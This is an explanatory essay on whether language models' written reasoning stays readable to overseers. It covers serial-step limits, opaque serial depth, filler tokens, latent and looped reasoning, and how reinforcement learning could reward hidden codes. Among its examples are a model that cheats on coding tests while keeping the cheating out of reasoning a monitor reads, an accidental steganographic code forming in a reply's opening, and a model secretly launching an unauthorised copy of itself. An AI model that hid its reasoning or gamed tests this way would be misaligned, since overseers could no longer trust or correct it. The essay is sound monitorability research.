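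Roger wasn't sure how strictly to interpret this. On the strictest reading, every part is too weak to take over, the planners only imitate people or follow fixed rules, and only the systems that act learn from experience in the world. He thought such an arrangement would struggle to compete, since a model that plans well is usually also good at writing code and manipulating people. On the loosest reading, the planners learn from results too, and the only requirement is that the parts communicate in English. Roger considered this version indistinguishable from translucent thoughts, with the same dangers.

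### Doubts about long, free-form reasoning

In a comment under the March post, Roger put the chance that the first AGIs would be strict open agents at 5%, compared with 20% for translucent thoughts. He thought that systems that write at length, or that developers train together, would probably be much more competitive than small independent parts. (The reasoning models that developers have released since 2024 do write at length.) The commenter he was answering, who had years of experience debugging complex software, disagreed. The commenter predicted that at least 90% of AIs doing work competitive with human professionals would be "stateless" open agents, which keep nothing from one step to the next and see only their instructions and the current input. Nobody could make a system reliable enough to check a bridge design or replace a car's brakes in any other way. (This prediction is about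 AIs in professional use, while Roger's figures are about the first AGIs, so both could be right.)

Roger replied that AIs with translucent thoughts are also mostly stateless. He said that joint training and long, free-form text set them apart and make hidden coordination possible. The commenter answered that such text is itself accumulated state, because each sentence a model writes changes what it will do next, and that accumulated state causes most software failures.

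The commenter also proposed a way to check for hidden information. Partway through a task, a different model takes over and continues from the text alone. If it does worse, the first model may have stored something in the text that only it could read. Another reader doubted that text would stay readable automatically or without major trade-offs, arguing that training a network to perform well makes its intermediate steps harder to interpret, even if they still look like text. The reader still found attempts to keep them readable interesting and not "automatically doomed".

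## Does the limit on steps in one forward pass force hard thinking into text?

Roger dropped two of Lanham's conditions because he believed that a model could not do an extremely hard task without writing down some of the work. He based this on a count of serial steps, which are computations that have to wait for the result of an earlier one. He counted each layer of the network as one step.

### From 96 steps to 96,000

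When GPT-3 processes a prompt, each of its 96 layers can use what the layer below produced at the same position and at earlier ones. An intermediate result can therefore pass to later positions, but each move takes it up a layer, and after 96 moves it is at the top. The limit is the same for a ten-word prompt and one that fills the model's context, because the model processes all positions in parallel.

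Writing a token extends the chain, because it carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where another 96 steps can build on it. For a model with *L* layers, the longest possible chains are:

first token: *L* steps

*N*th token: *N* × *L* steps

GPT-3 can take 96 steps for an immediate answer and up to 96,000 by the time it has written 1,000 tokens. Many tokens, such as "the" or "therefore", carry no useful result. If only one token in ten helps, as Roger supposed for illustration, 9,600 steps remain, a hundred times as many as in one pass.

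The model does about the same total amount of arithmetic whether it reads 1,000 tokens or writes them. But when it writes, later arithmetic can use the results of earlier arithmetic. This matters for tasks where each stage depends on the one before, and Roger thought that planning to deceive people and take control was such a task.

GPT-3 has 96 layers, so writing 1,000 tokens lets it apply at most 96,000 layers in sequence. It is still much less powerful than a network with 96,000 layers would be, because text carries little information from one pass to the next. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most 16 bits, whereas each layer of GPT-3 passes 12,288 numbers to the next.

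### Where the figure of 2,000 layers comes from

Roger estimated in a footnote to *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* that models with many more than 2,000 layers would be too expensive to train before 2030.

He started with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 80 layers and 70 billion parameters. For the upper end, he used an estimate, based on the size of the human genome, of the computation needed to train a human-level AI. According to the Chinchilla scaling results, the best use of that much computation would be to train a model with about 3,000 trillion parameters, about 43,000 times as many as Chinchilla.

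Such a model would not have 43,000 times as many layers, since developers make the layers wider as well as adding more of them. Roger's figure is what results if the number of layers grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the number of parameters:

80 × 43,000^0.3 ≈ 1,960

Roger also fitted the relationship to existing models. A fit to Google's PaLM models gave 1,820 layers for the same number of parameters, and a combined fit to PaLM, GPT-3 and the open Pythia models gave 1,270. He called all of this highly speculative. Models of a given size work about equally well with quite different numbers of layers, so the trend is much looser than the trends for data and computation.

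### How many steps does a takeover plan need?

The limit on layers helps overseers only if an effective plan to defeat humanity takes more steps than one forward pass allows. Roger claimed that it takes more than 2,000, without a calculation to support it. He wrote that "2000 steps doesn't feel enough", and that even imagining one possible scenario takes many steps. He also compared models with people, who need minutes to come up with a complex deceptive plan. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so two minutes of thought allows more than 100,000 firings in a row.

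This comparison shows how many steps people have available, which may be far more than the plan requires. It also equates one neuron firing with one transformer layer, although a layer can combine thousands of numbers from every earlier position in the text. Neither the 2,000 steps nor his earlier figure of 1,000 came from a measurement.

Roger acknowledged that a few thousand steps might be enough for an advanced plan, and that people might fail to plan that quickly only because the brain is less efficient than a network trained by gradient descent. Developers might also find ways to train transformers with many times more layers, or a design with more internal steps might outcompete the transformer. He suggested experiments with small networks, simple mathematical models or human subjects to find the fewest steps needed for creative and powerful planning.

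### What theorists have proved

Some results in complexity theory, the study of how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, support the first half of Roger's argument. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarises several of them. In 2023, Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit of simple gates can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input. The circuit may get wider as the input grows, but only at a moderate (polynomial) rate, and some of its gates may output the majority value of their inputs.

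Composing permutations is one problem that theorists believe is outside this class. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone repeatedly swaps them, two at a time. The task is to read the list of swaps and give the final order. A model that writes down the order after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time. If the model has to answer immediately, no fixed number of layers should be enough for lists of every length.

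Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately Feng and colleagues, also showed in 2023 that transformers can solve problems outside TC⁰ if they write a long enough chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) added to this work. Written steps can therefore extend what the network can compute, as well as help it apply methods it has already learned.

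These theorems are harder to apply to a real model because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For example, instead of following the cup swaps one by one, a network can merge them in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds of merging. Even if each round used several layers, a 96-layer model could in principle handle any list that fits into GPT-3's context. A task that takes a person a thousand steps may therefore take a network far fewer, which is a problem for Roger's comparison with human thinking time.

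Not every task can be compressed like this. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a 1987 result about planning when actions have partly random effects. If some widely held conjectures are true, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can't solve this kind of planning problem in general. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that planning needs serial steps. But to escape oversight, a model would need only one good enough plan for its own situation, not a method that works for every planning problem, and no theorem gives the number of steps for finding one such plan.

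### Thinking behind a row of dots

A model could also try to get around the limit with filler text, such as the rows of dots in Lanham and colleagues' 2023 experiments. Pfau and colleagues tested how much a transformer can gain from the extra forward passes that filler provides.

One of their tasks, 3SUM, gives the model a list of two-digit items such as 01, 10, 73 and 27 and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in both digit positions, counting only the last digit of each sum. The answer here is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits. A layer of attention is good at comparing pairs, but the task is about triples, and a list of 12 items contains 220 triples and only 66 pairs.

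The researchers trained a small transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters. When it had to answer immediately, it did poorly on the longer lists, even with five times as much training. With a row of dots before the answer, it reached 100% accuracy. The model can use each dot to work on a different pair, without showing any of this work in the text. One layer adds the pair, the next looks for a third item that brings the total to zero, and the final position checks whether one was found at any dot.

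But filler dots don't lengthen the chain of serial steps. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. GPT-3 with 1,000 dots could do much more work in parallel, but it would still have only 96 steps in a row. Pfau and colleagues explain that, for the same reason, a transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens stays within TC⁰.

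The model that looks after a company's servers might check a thousand accounts for weak passwords while writing harmless text, because no check depends on another. It could not plan a long series of moves this way if each move depended on the outcome of the last. Filler therefore does not change Roger's count, but a model that can compare a thousand options without writing the comparison down may need fewer written steps to choose a plan.

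To learn to use the dots, the small transformer also needed training examples that split the problem into independent pieces. Examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning, were not enough. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler. Greenblatt's experiments showed that some stronger models now benefit from it.

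### Measuring depth without counting layers

Roger's unit, the layer, works well enough for comparing ordinary transformers, but it has no exact definition. An attention layer takes more sequential steps than a simple linear layer, and engineers could reasonably count the normalisation between layers as a layer or leave it out. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind therefore proposed a measure called opaque serial depth.

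They treat the network as a circuit whose gates each take at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers then takes three rounds. The first turns four pairs into four sums, the second turns those into two, and the third gives the total. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, and a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same thing. The circuit must also be reasonably small, because otherwise a huge table of every possible input and its output could make almost any computation look shallow.

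Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path in a computation that doesn't include a point people can read. In a transformer that reasons in text, every token is readable, so the longest opaque path is one forward pass. Writing 1,000 tokens makes the whole computation much longer but leaves its opaque depth almost unchanged. In designs that return internal numbers to the bottom layer instead of tokens, each additional pass adds its full depth to the opaque path.

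Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually impractical, so researchers construct one circuit and use its depth as an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds from 4,490 for the one-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Their software produces a rougher estimate, about 28% higher, in seconds. They used the software to argue that mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. The comparison is loose because their mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and the Gemma model had 48.

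They also warned that a readable point is only a snapshot of part of the computation. Suppose a model revises a whole draft at once, and its answer changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". Someone could read both drafts and still not know why the answer changed.

### Which text counts as readable?

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest counting an output as readable if training directly pushed it to imitate human text or look good to people, and put little pressure on it to do anything else. The written reasoning of a model that has only learned to imitate text and follow instructions meets both criteria. Reasoning models are less clear, because reinforcement learning also rewards them for writing whatever helps them succeed. The researchers expected these models' written reasoning to remain readable for the time being,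 but thought that much more reinforcement learning could change this.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published its own version of the measure in September 2026. It wanted one that a company could apply before training a model, when nobody knows yet how readable its text will be. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replace the vague limit on other training pressures with firmer rules. They count an output as readable if it meets three requirements:

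- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- It contains only tokens that got their meaning from that training, so developers can't add a private vocabulary.
- Developers haven't modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.

Without the last requirement, a developer could meet the others by training one network to turn a model's internal numbers into fluent English and another to turn the English back into numbers. The English would look like reasoning but would only encode the numbers.

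Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed under these rules, even if it makes the reasoning illegible. Sheffield and colleagues chose this because judging legibility would mean waiting until after training. A low opaque depth therefore limits how long a model can reason without writing, but the model can still write text that nobody can follow, so an overseer also has to know whether the text is useful.

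### GPT-3 in the new units

For a standard transformer, Redwood's depth is roughly

*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width, meaning how many numbers represent each position, and *S* the length of the context in tokens. The half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the long sums inside each layer, most of them across the width and one across the context.

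GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens. The logarithm of the width is about 13.6, which rounds up to 14, and that of the context is exactly 11:

96 × (4 × 14 + 11 + 17) = 96 × 84 = 8,064

Extending the context to about two million tokens would raise the depth only from 84 to 94, or 12%, while doubling the number of layers would double the depth. A model can therefore read far more text than GPT-3 without gaining much room for unwritten serial reasoning.

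Redwood's depth of 8,064 for GPT-3 and Roger's limit of 2,000 are in different units. Roger counts each layer as one step, so GPT-3 takes 96 steps and is below his limit. A model with 2,000 layers and GPT-3's width and context would have a depth of 168,000 by Redwood's measure. Redwood's and DeepMind's depth measures also differ. The smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 26 layers, has a depth of 1,954 by Redwood's calculation and 4,490 by DeepMind's, because Redwood allows each gate to do more.

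### Are models getting deeper?

So far, depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that no open model with written reasoning exceeded a depth of 17,000 in their units, about a tenth of the depth of the 2,000-layer model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 61 layers, fewer than GPT-3. Across open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, depth would grow by about 22% a year, and going from 96 layers to 2,000 would take around 15 years. Roger's limit for 2030 therefore seems likely to hold as long as developers keep using ordinary transformers.

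Outsiders know less about the depth of closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in 2026 that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders cannot turn this into a number. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models between GPT-4 and Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models, which might have contributed to its lower monitorability.

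Depth can also mislead because trivial steps count as much as important ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high score, but about 12,200 steps on the path that produces it come from repeatedly rescaling small tables of 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues accept that this rescaling can't support any dangerous reasoning and call the score a flaw in their definition.

The measure has made the first half of Roger's argument much more exact, but the second half has not advanced. Sheffield and colleagues say that tasks such as secretly starting an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company "seem to require a lot of serial cognition", but they don't estimate how much. Without that estimate, a company can tell whether its new model is deeper than its last one, but not whether either is too shallow to plan such a task without writing out its reasoning.

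### What models solve without writing

Testing models directly avoids the problem of units, though the tasks so far are much simpler than a takeover plan. In *Reading Between the Dots*, DeepSeek V3 answered 61% of a set of two-step questions about letter positions with no written reasoning, and 70% with filler between the question and the answer. On questions that required adding two facts, 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet. The three-minute problems mentioned earlier, which frontier models solve about half the time without a chain of thought, are a harder test. Sheffield and colleagues caution that such scores are hard to interpret, because a model may do badly when it isn't trying or is hiding its ability, and fine-tuning it to draw out its best performance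 may teach it something it couldn't do before.

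## Why would a model trained on human text keep reasoning in it?

The limit on serial steps can at most force a model to write something down. It doesn't guarantee that people can read it, or that developers will keep building models that write. In November 2022, Roger argued that the text would be readable because these models imitate human text. In March 2023, he added that systems that reason in text would outperform those that reason in some other way.

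### The argument from imitation

The November argument, outlined earlier, comes down to three steps:

1. Human text contains very little reasoning that people couldn't follow if they tried hard.
2. A model trained only to predict this text has no ready-made way to hide its thoughts, and no reason to.
3. Working out a reason and a code takes more serial steps than one forward pass allows, so the first signs of hiding would appear in readable text.

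Roger admitted that some text on the internet contains hidden messages. He guessed there was too little such text for a model to develop special machinery for reading it, but he didn't know how much would be enough.

One commenter asked why a model that imitates liars wouldn't learn to deceive its readers. Roger answered that people who write lies plan them in their heads. A model can learn from their text to write one thing when it believes another, but not how to store the next stage of a plan inside the lie, because the people who wrote it never had to do that.

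Another commenter explained why pretraining wouldn't produce a code by accident. During pretraining, the model predicts documents that already exist. Whatever word it would have chosen, the next prediction starts from the word in the document. A message hidden in the model's own choices would never reach a later prediction, so it couldn't reduce the model's error. The parts of the network that write the code and the parts that read it would also have to develop together. (This protection ends once developers train a model on text it has written itself.)

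Step 3 relies on the serial limit and shares its main weakness, which is that nobody has measured how many steps a model needs to find a motive for using a code and the code itself. Roger listed this among the ways he could be wrong. The code could be as simple as an extra comma, as long as the model's later passes interpreted it the same way.

Step 2 assumes that the model has no goals of its own. A model that picked up a goal in training would already have a reason to hide something, whereas a pure predictor would have to work one out from scratch. Roger stated this assumption in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, limiting the claim to models trained purely on human text and "without strong inner optimizers", meaning without a part that pursues its own aims. That is a large exception, because deceptive alignment is about models with goals of their own. For such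 models, the argument relies almost entirely on the serial limit.

### Why text might beat the alternatives

A developer could also build a model that reasons without text, by passing the network's internal numbers directly from one step to the next. Roger expected such designs to lose out to models that reason in text, partly because he considered sampling "a feature, not a bug". He thought that choosing a token selects the important information, removes noise and commits the model to one line of reasoning.

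In the library problem, the model can calculate 17 × 24 by splitting the 17 shelves into 10 and 7, which gives 240 + 168, or by splitting the 24 books on each shelf into 20 and 4, which gives 340 + 68. Both methods give 408, but mixing them, as in 240 + 68, gives a wrong answer. Once the model has written "Ten shelves hold 240 books", all its later passes can follow the same method, and they receive exactly "240", however noisy the numbers that produced it were.

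Text also keeps the model's input close to its pretraining data. A model that has learned to read worked solutions can read its own, so it can benefit from extra steps with little further learning. To use its raw internal numbers as input, it would need new circuits, which Roger thought would be hard to build with reinforcement learning. Next-token prediction provides feedback at every word, but reinforcement learning may give only a single reward for the answer after thousands of steps of reasoning, so a half-developed internal language would bring no reward.

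Roger expected the same obstacle to keep models reasoning in English. He acknowledged that English is far from the best language for reasoning and that a model could pack more into its 50,000 tokens. But the model would first have to relearn how to read, write and reason with tokens used that way. He also said that if reinforcement learning turned out to be much more powerful than he expected, models could make their scratchpads opaque or stop needing them.

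### What words leave out

The main objection is that text carries very little information from one pass to the next. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues add that most words in a reasoning trace only keep the sentences fluent and a few require difficult planning, yet the model spends nearly the same amount of computation on each. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues also consider it wasteful to reduce computationally intensive internal reasoning to one token at a time.

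Roger answers that a wider channel helps only if the model has learned to use it. Both sides also appeal to the brain. Roger observed that his conscious thoughts seem to come in discrete units, while Hao and colleagues cite scans in which the brain's language areas stay largely inactive during reasoning. Neither observation is strong evidence of what a transformer can learn.

Another objection is that people write down only part of their thinking. Geiping and colleagues hope that internal reasoning can capture abilities hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking and physical intuition. A commenter on Roger's November post gave the example of chess endgame tables, which list the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. Most of these moves have no short explanation. The commenter concluded that developers can have only two of three things: superhuman ability, an accurate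 record of the reasoning, and a record people can understand. Roger replied that a human-level system with an accurate and readable record would be enough for a lot of safety research. This is a reasonable answer for the first such systems, but it gives no reason to expect readable reasoning from their successors.

Human text also gives models practice at skipping steps. Another commenter pointed out that the answer sheet for a mathematics test contains the results of a lot of thinking but not the thinking, so a model can predict it well only by doing the work internally. Roger agreed that a vastly more powerful model could do everything internally. But he predicted that until about the time of AGI, people who had to answer mathematics questions by intuition would easily beat models that had to answer immediately. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the three-minute problems that frontier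 models now often solve without a chain of thought.

Roger accepted that writers unconsciously put information into text, and that a reader might not be able to recover it from a model's imitation. He doubted that this mattered for the most dangerous plans, because people don't make significant progress on such plans in writing without consciously thinking about them.

### Moving the steps into the layers

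Eight months after Roger's second post, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, trained small models to work through problems internally instead of writing out the steps. Their "teacher" was a version of GPT-2 that did write out its steps. From each of its solutions they took one internal state per layer, using low layers for the beginning of the solution and higher layers for later parts. They trained a "student" to answer from these states, and an "emulator" to predict the states from the question alone. The emulator therefore works through the solution layer by layer, from lowest to highest. They then joined the emulator to the student and trained them together on final answers.

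When trained in the ordinary way to answer immediately, the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly only 2% of the time. The new method raised this to 96%, compared with 100% when the model wrote out its steps, and was about five times as fast as writing them. With the new method, the 12-layer GPT-2 Small got 97% on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit ones. This fits Roger's claim about serial steps, since the shallower network seems to have had too few layers for the longer problems. The method did much worse on school-level word problems. GPT-2 Medium got 22% right, compared with 17% for immediate answers and 44% for written reasoning, even though the researchers had used GPT-4 to generate hundreds of thousands of extra training problems.

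The word problems also support Roger's view of sampling. If someone has 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher might write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator trained to minimise its average error will predict a state halfway between the two, which matches neither. Deng and colleagues fixed this by having the emulator choose among possible tokens at each layer, which raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy on their validation problems from 11.2% to 20.2%.

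Before the final round of training, Deng and colleagues could translate the emulator's choices back into words that resembled the teacher's steps. The final round raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy from 9.4% to 21.9%, but the translations no longer made sense. The researchers list this loss of transparency as a limitation.

### Feeding internal states back in

Deng's method still has to fit all the reasoning into one pass. Hao and colleagues removed that limit with a design called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". When the model reasons, it feeds the numbers from its top layer straight back into the bottom layer as its next input, instead of choosing a token. Each of these "continuous thoughts" adds another full serial pass through the model without producing any text for a person to read.

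The model learns this gradually, starting with written solutions. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning remains. They tested GPT-2 on the word problems in GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories. In one of these sets, ProsQA, which they designed to require more planning, the model has to decide, for example, whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus by finding a path through statements such as "Every terpus is a brimpus".

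| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Gradual removal of steps, with nothing in their place | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Gradual removal of steps, with pause tokens in their place | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Continuous thoughts without the gradual training | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

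On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues attribute this to Coconut's ability to keep several possibilities open. They interrupted the model after each continuous thought and made it continue in words, which showed how likely it considered each next step. In one puzzle, it first gave the highest probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". One thought later it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach only through a different category. A model that had to write after the first thought might have committed to "lempus". If they are right, choosing a single path can be a weakness, contrary to what Roger expected.

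The table gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Models that went through the same gradual training without continuous thoughts did almost as well on ProsQA, so most of the gain may come from the training schedule. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not have been what limited models on the logic puzzles. Continuous thoughts helped more on GSM8K, where they added at least ten points over the same schedule without them. Coconut used about a third as many tokens as written reasoning on that benchmark, but it was almost nine points less accurate.

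The last row of the table supports Roger. Without written solutions to learn from, the model did no better than one that answered immediately. The gains also shrank in larger models. On GSM8K, Coconut raised accuracy over immediate answers from 26.0% to 31.7% in a three-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 42.2% to 43.6% in an eight-billion-parameter one. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models have had so much training on language that switching away from it is harder. Training is also slow, because each thought depends on the result of the one before. A model with six thoughts needs seven passes in a row, whereas ordinary training processes a whole written solution at once.

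### Looping the same layers

Geiping and colleagues avoided the switch by building internal reasoning into pretraining. Their model has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. Two layers convert the text into internal states, four form a block that the model can run repeatedly, and two turn the result into a prediction. On every loop, the block receives its own previous output and the converted text. With *r* loops, the effective number of layers is

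2 + 4*r* + 2

so 32 loops give 132 layers, more than GPT-3 has. During training, the researchers varied the number of loops at random, with an average of 32, so that users could later choose how long the model should think before each token.

This avoids the problem of sparse rewards that Roger raised. The model learns to use its loops from ordinary next-token prediction, which gives it feedback at every token, and it needs no worked solutions to copy. Looping also weakens Roger's estimate that models would stay below 2,000 layers until 2030. He based it on how many parameters a deeper network would need, but extra loops add no parameters. This model would reach 2,000 effective layers after 499 loops, although that is far more than it trained with, and more loops don't necessarily produce better reasoning.

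Geiping and colleagues report that additional loops improved results on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes dramatically, until the model was using as much computation as one with 50 billion parameters. Results on GSM8K problems kept improving over more loops than results on the science questions in OpenBookQA, which presumably require less reasoning. The researchers were able to do only one large training run, with data weighted heavily towards code and mathematics, and they call the model a proof of concept. They see looping as an addition to written reasoning. A looped model still writes tokens, but it can do more computation between them.

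Looping has practical drawbacks. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop takes another full pass through the repeated block, so the user waits longer. In standard implementations, the model also stores separate data for every layer in every loop, which can use too much memory for small devices. The paper's subtitle recommends that models "Only Loop Once". Geiping and colleagues argue that long written traces also need a lot of memory, and that a looped model can share stored data between loops.

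### Latent reasoning in 2026

Researchers have continued both approaches. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies Coconut alongside CODI, a 2025 method that trains a model to match a teacher's internal states at particular points in a written solution. Its experiments used models with up to four billion parameters. *LoRi* (2026) trains a student to match the broad pattern of the teacher's internal states over the whole solution instead of matching individual steps, and the student can still write out its steps. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) and *RecurTrace* (2026), from August and September, continue the work on looped models.

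Coconut, CODI and LoRi all learn their internal reasoning from written solutions. Roger was right that a private language is hard to learn from scratch, but a model can apparently learn one by starting with text and gradually using less of it. Looped models can learn to reason internally without starting from written solutions.

None of this work shows that a frontier developer has adopted latent reasoning. Most of Hao's co-authors worked at Meta and several of Deng's at Microsoft, so large companies have at least explored the idea, but in models far smaller than the ones they sell. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* says developers could switch to latent reasoning soon. Outsiders can't inspect closed models to check whether any have. Jakub Pachocki has said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Assuming he would have counted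 repeated passes through the same layers, this is some evidence that OpenAI hasn't switched.

### Building models that write more

The same post proposes a way to push models in the opposite direction. Lanham's suggestion of using a shallower model would also make it write more, but the post considers this too inefficient. A small model would need a great deal of reinforcement learning to match a large one, and reinforcement learning improves a model less than pretraining does for the same computing power. Some operations, such as recalling a fact, are also much more efficient inside a single pass than in text.

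They prefer the early exits described above. When a word is easy to predict, an ordinary model can use its spare layers to prepare for later words, and the exits are meant to discourage this. A small component every five layers estimates whether the model can stop there. In the first stage of training, the model learns to stop where an intermediate layer makes nearly the same prediction as the last one. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and penalises the average number of layers used.

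The researchers tested the first stage on a 28-layer version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave it 50 GSM8K problems, and GPT-5 rated the coherence of the answers out of 10.

| Setting | Tokens with an early exit | Layers saved on average | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 8.9 |
| Cautious | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| Standard | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| Aggressive | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 |

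At the standard setting, the model skipped fewer than two of its 28 layers per token on average, so it could still do plenty of reasoning without writing it down. Its writing was already noticeably less coherent. The first stage trains the model to reproduce its original text, so these results can't show whether early exits make a model write more of its reasoning. That depends on the second stage, which was still in development. The researchers worry that the model might respond by writing filler that looks like reasoning, to gain extra passes for a decision it has already made in its early layers. They plan to check for this by replacing parts of the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

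## What does training pressure do to readable reasoning?

Roger's argument from imitation applied only to models that learn by predicting human text. In the same November 2022 post, he predicted that it would not hold for models trained with RLHF, because they would find ways around supervision of their written reasoning. Nearly every model people use today has gone through some form of reinforcement learning, so his prediction about RLHF matters more for current systems than his argument from imitation.

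### Why a reward can favour hidden reasoning

Roger considered two kinds of training. If developers reward only the final answer and never look at the scratchpad, its text doesn't have to make sense. People often can't follow each other's notes, and a model's notes could be much stranger. If developers also reward or penalise the reasoning, a thought they penalise may still help the model get the right answer, and training then favours wording that passes the thought on to later steps without the overseers noticing.

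Roger also returned to his comparison with an adult whose thoughts are visible to a group of five-year-olds. An adult who fooled the children would probably do it by self-deception, acting on something without consciously thinking it. He guessed that people learn self-deception through reward, because it saves effort and makes them better liars. This is weak evidence about language models, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on it.

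Suppose a model gets 1 point for code that passes a test. It can write proper code, which passes 40% of the time, or cheat, which works 90% of the time. A monitor reads the reasoning, catches 95% of the cheating that the model writes about, and takes away 1 point each time. The average rewards are:

| What the model does | Only the code is graded | The reasoning is graded too |
|---|---|---|
| Writes proper code | 0.40 | 0.40 |
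| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Cheats and leaves it out | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A model rewarded only for its code gains nothing by hiding that it cheats. Once a monitor's verdict on its reasoning also affects the reward, the model gets the most reward by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning, and a larger penalty doesn't change that.

The last row assumes the model can cheat just as well without writing about it. If the cheating takes many serial steps, silent attempts might work only 30% of the time, and proper code would then earn more reward. Roger's limit on serial steps could give some protection here too, unless the model learns to write its plan in a form the monitor doesn't recognise.

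### A code that starts by accident

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something a model already does occasionally, so a hidden code must first appear before training can strengthen it. In a 2023 comment on Roger's post, the writer Gwern described how such a code could arise without any intention to deceive.

Training a model to give the short, correct answers that human raters like could teach it to hide its working in ordinary-looking text. Models of that time usually had to write out their working to get a correct answer, which made the answer long. But most words are easy to predict, so each forward pass has spare computing power that could go towards the problem. Gwern imagined a model that has to calculate 42 × 42 and is undecided between two guesses. By chance, writing "a" in its polite opening sentence makes the lower guess slightly more likely, and writing "an" does the same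 for the higher one. If the model writes "a", then gives the lower guess and is right, the reward makes it more likely to do both again. Commas might later let the opening distinguish four possibilities instead of two. Eventually the opening could carry 25 bits of working towards the answer, 1,764, and the raters would approve of the reply because it looked short and correct.

A code hidden in the opening of the reasoning can help only if the forward passes that write the opening have already computed something useful about the answer. Nobody had seen a language model invent such a code, but *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) describes a precedent in image processing. A network called CycleGAN, trained to convert one kind of image into another and back, hid information about the original in the converted image, which let it reconstruct the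 original more accurately. Training can adjust pixels smoothly, though, whereas a language model would have to find a code by chance while trying out words.

Another commenter objected that RLHF was making answers longer, not shorter. When asked how many times a circle and a triangle can intersect, GPT-4 immediately gave the correct answer, six, and then explained it at length. The commenter said that a company that wanted short answers could have one model reason at length and another summarise the result. Gwern replied that raters are lazy and prefer answers they can judge quickly. After OpenAI released o1, the commenter wrote that the prediction about summaries had come true. That seems fair, and a separate summary removes much of the pressure in Gwern's example. But companies still pay for every token in a trace, so they have a reason to prefer shorter traces.

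### How a code could spread

Roger worried that such a code would pass from one model to the next. Developers train new models on text from the internet, which now includes a lot of writing by older models. If some of that text contains a code, a new model has to learn the code to predict the text well. Removing harmful answers from the data wouldn't help, because harmless answers could also contain the code. The only remedy Roger knew of was to leave out all text by models trained with RLHF.

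Gwern compared such text to a cheat sheet, since a model that learns the code can predict answers it would otherwise have to work out. A single model could start using a code, and every later model that trained on its text could pick it up. Gwern was also wary of watermarks, the hidden patterns that companies can add to text to show that an AI wrote it, because a watermark is already a code. The commenter who had predicted the summaries thought this risk was small because the watermarking scheme under discussion used cryptography that training was very unlikely to break.

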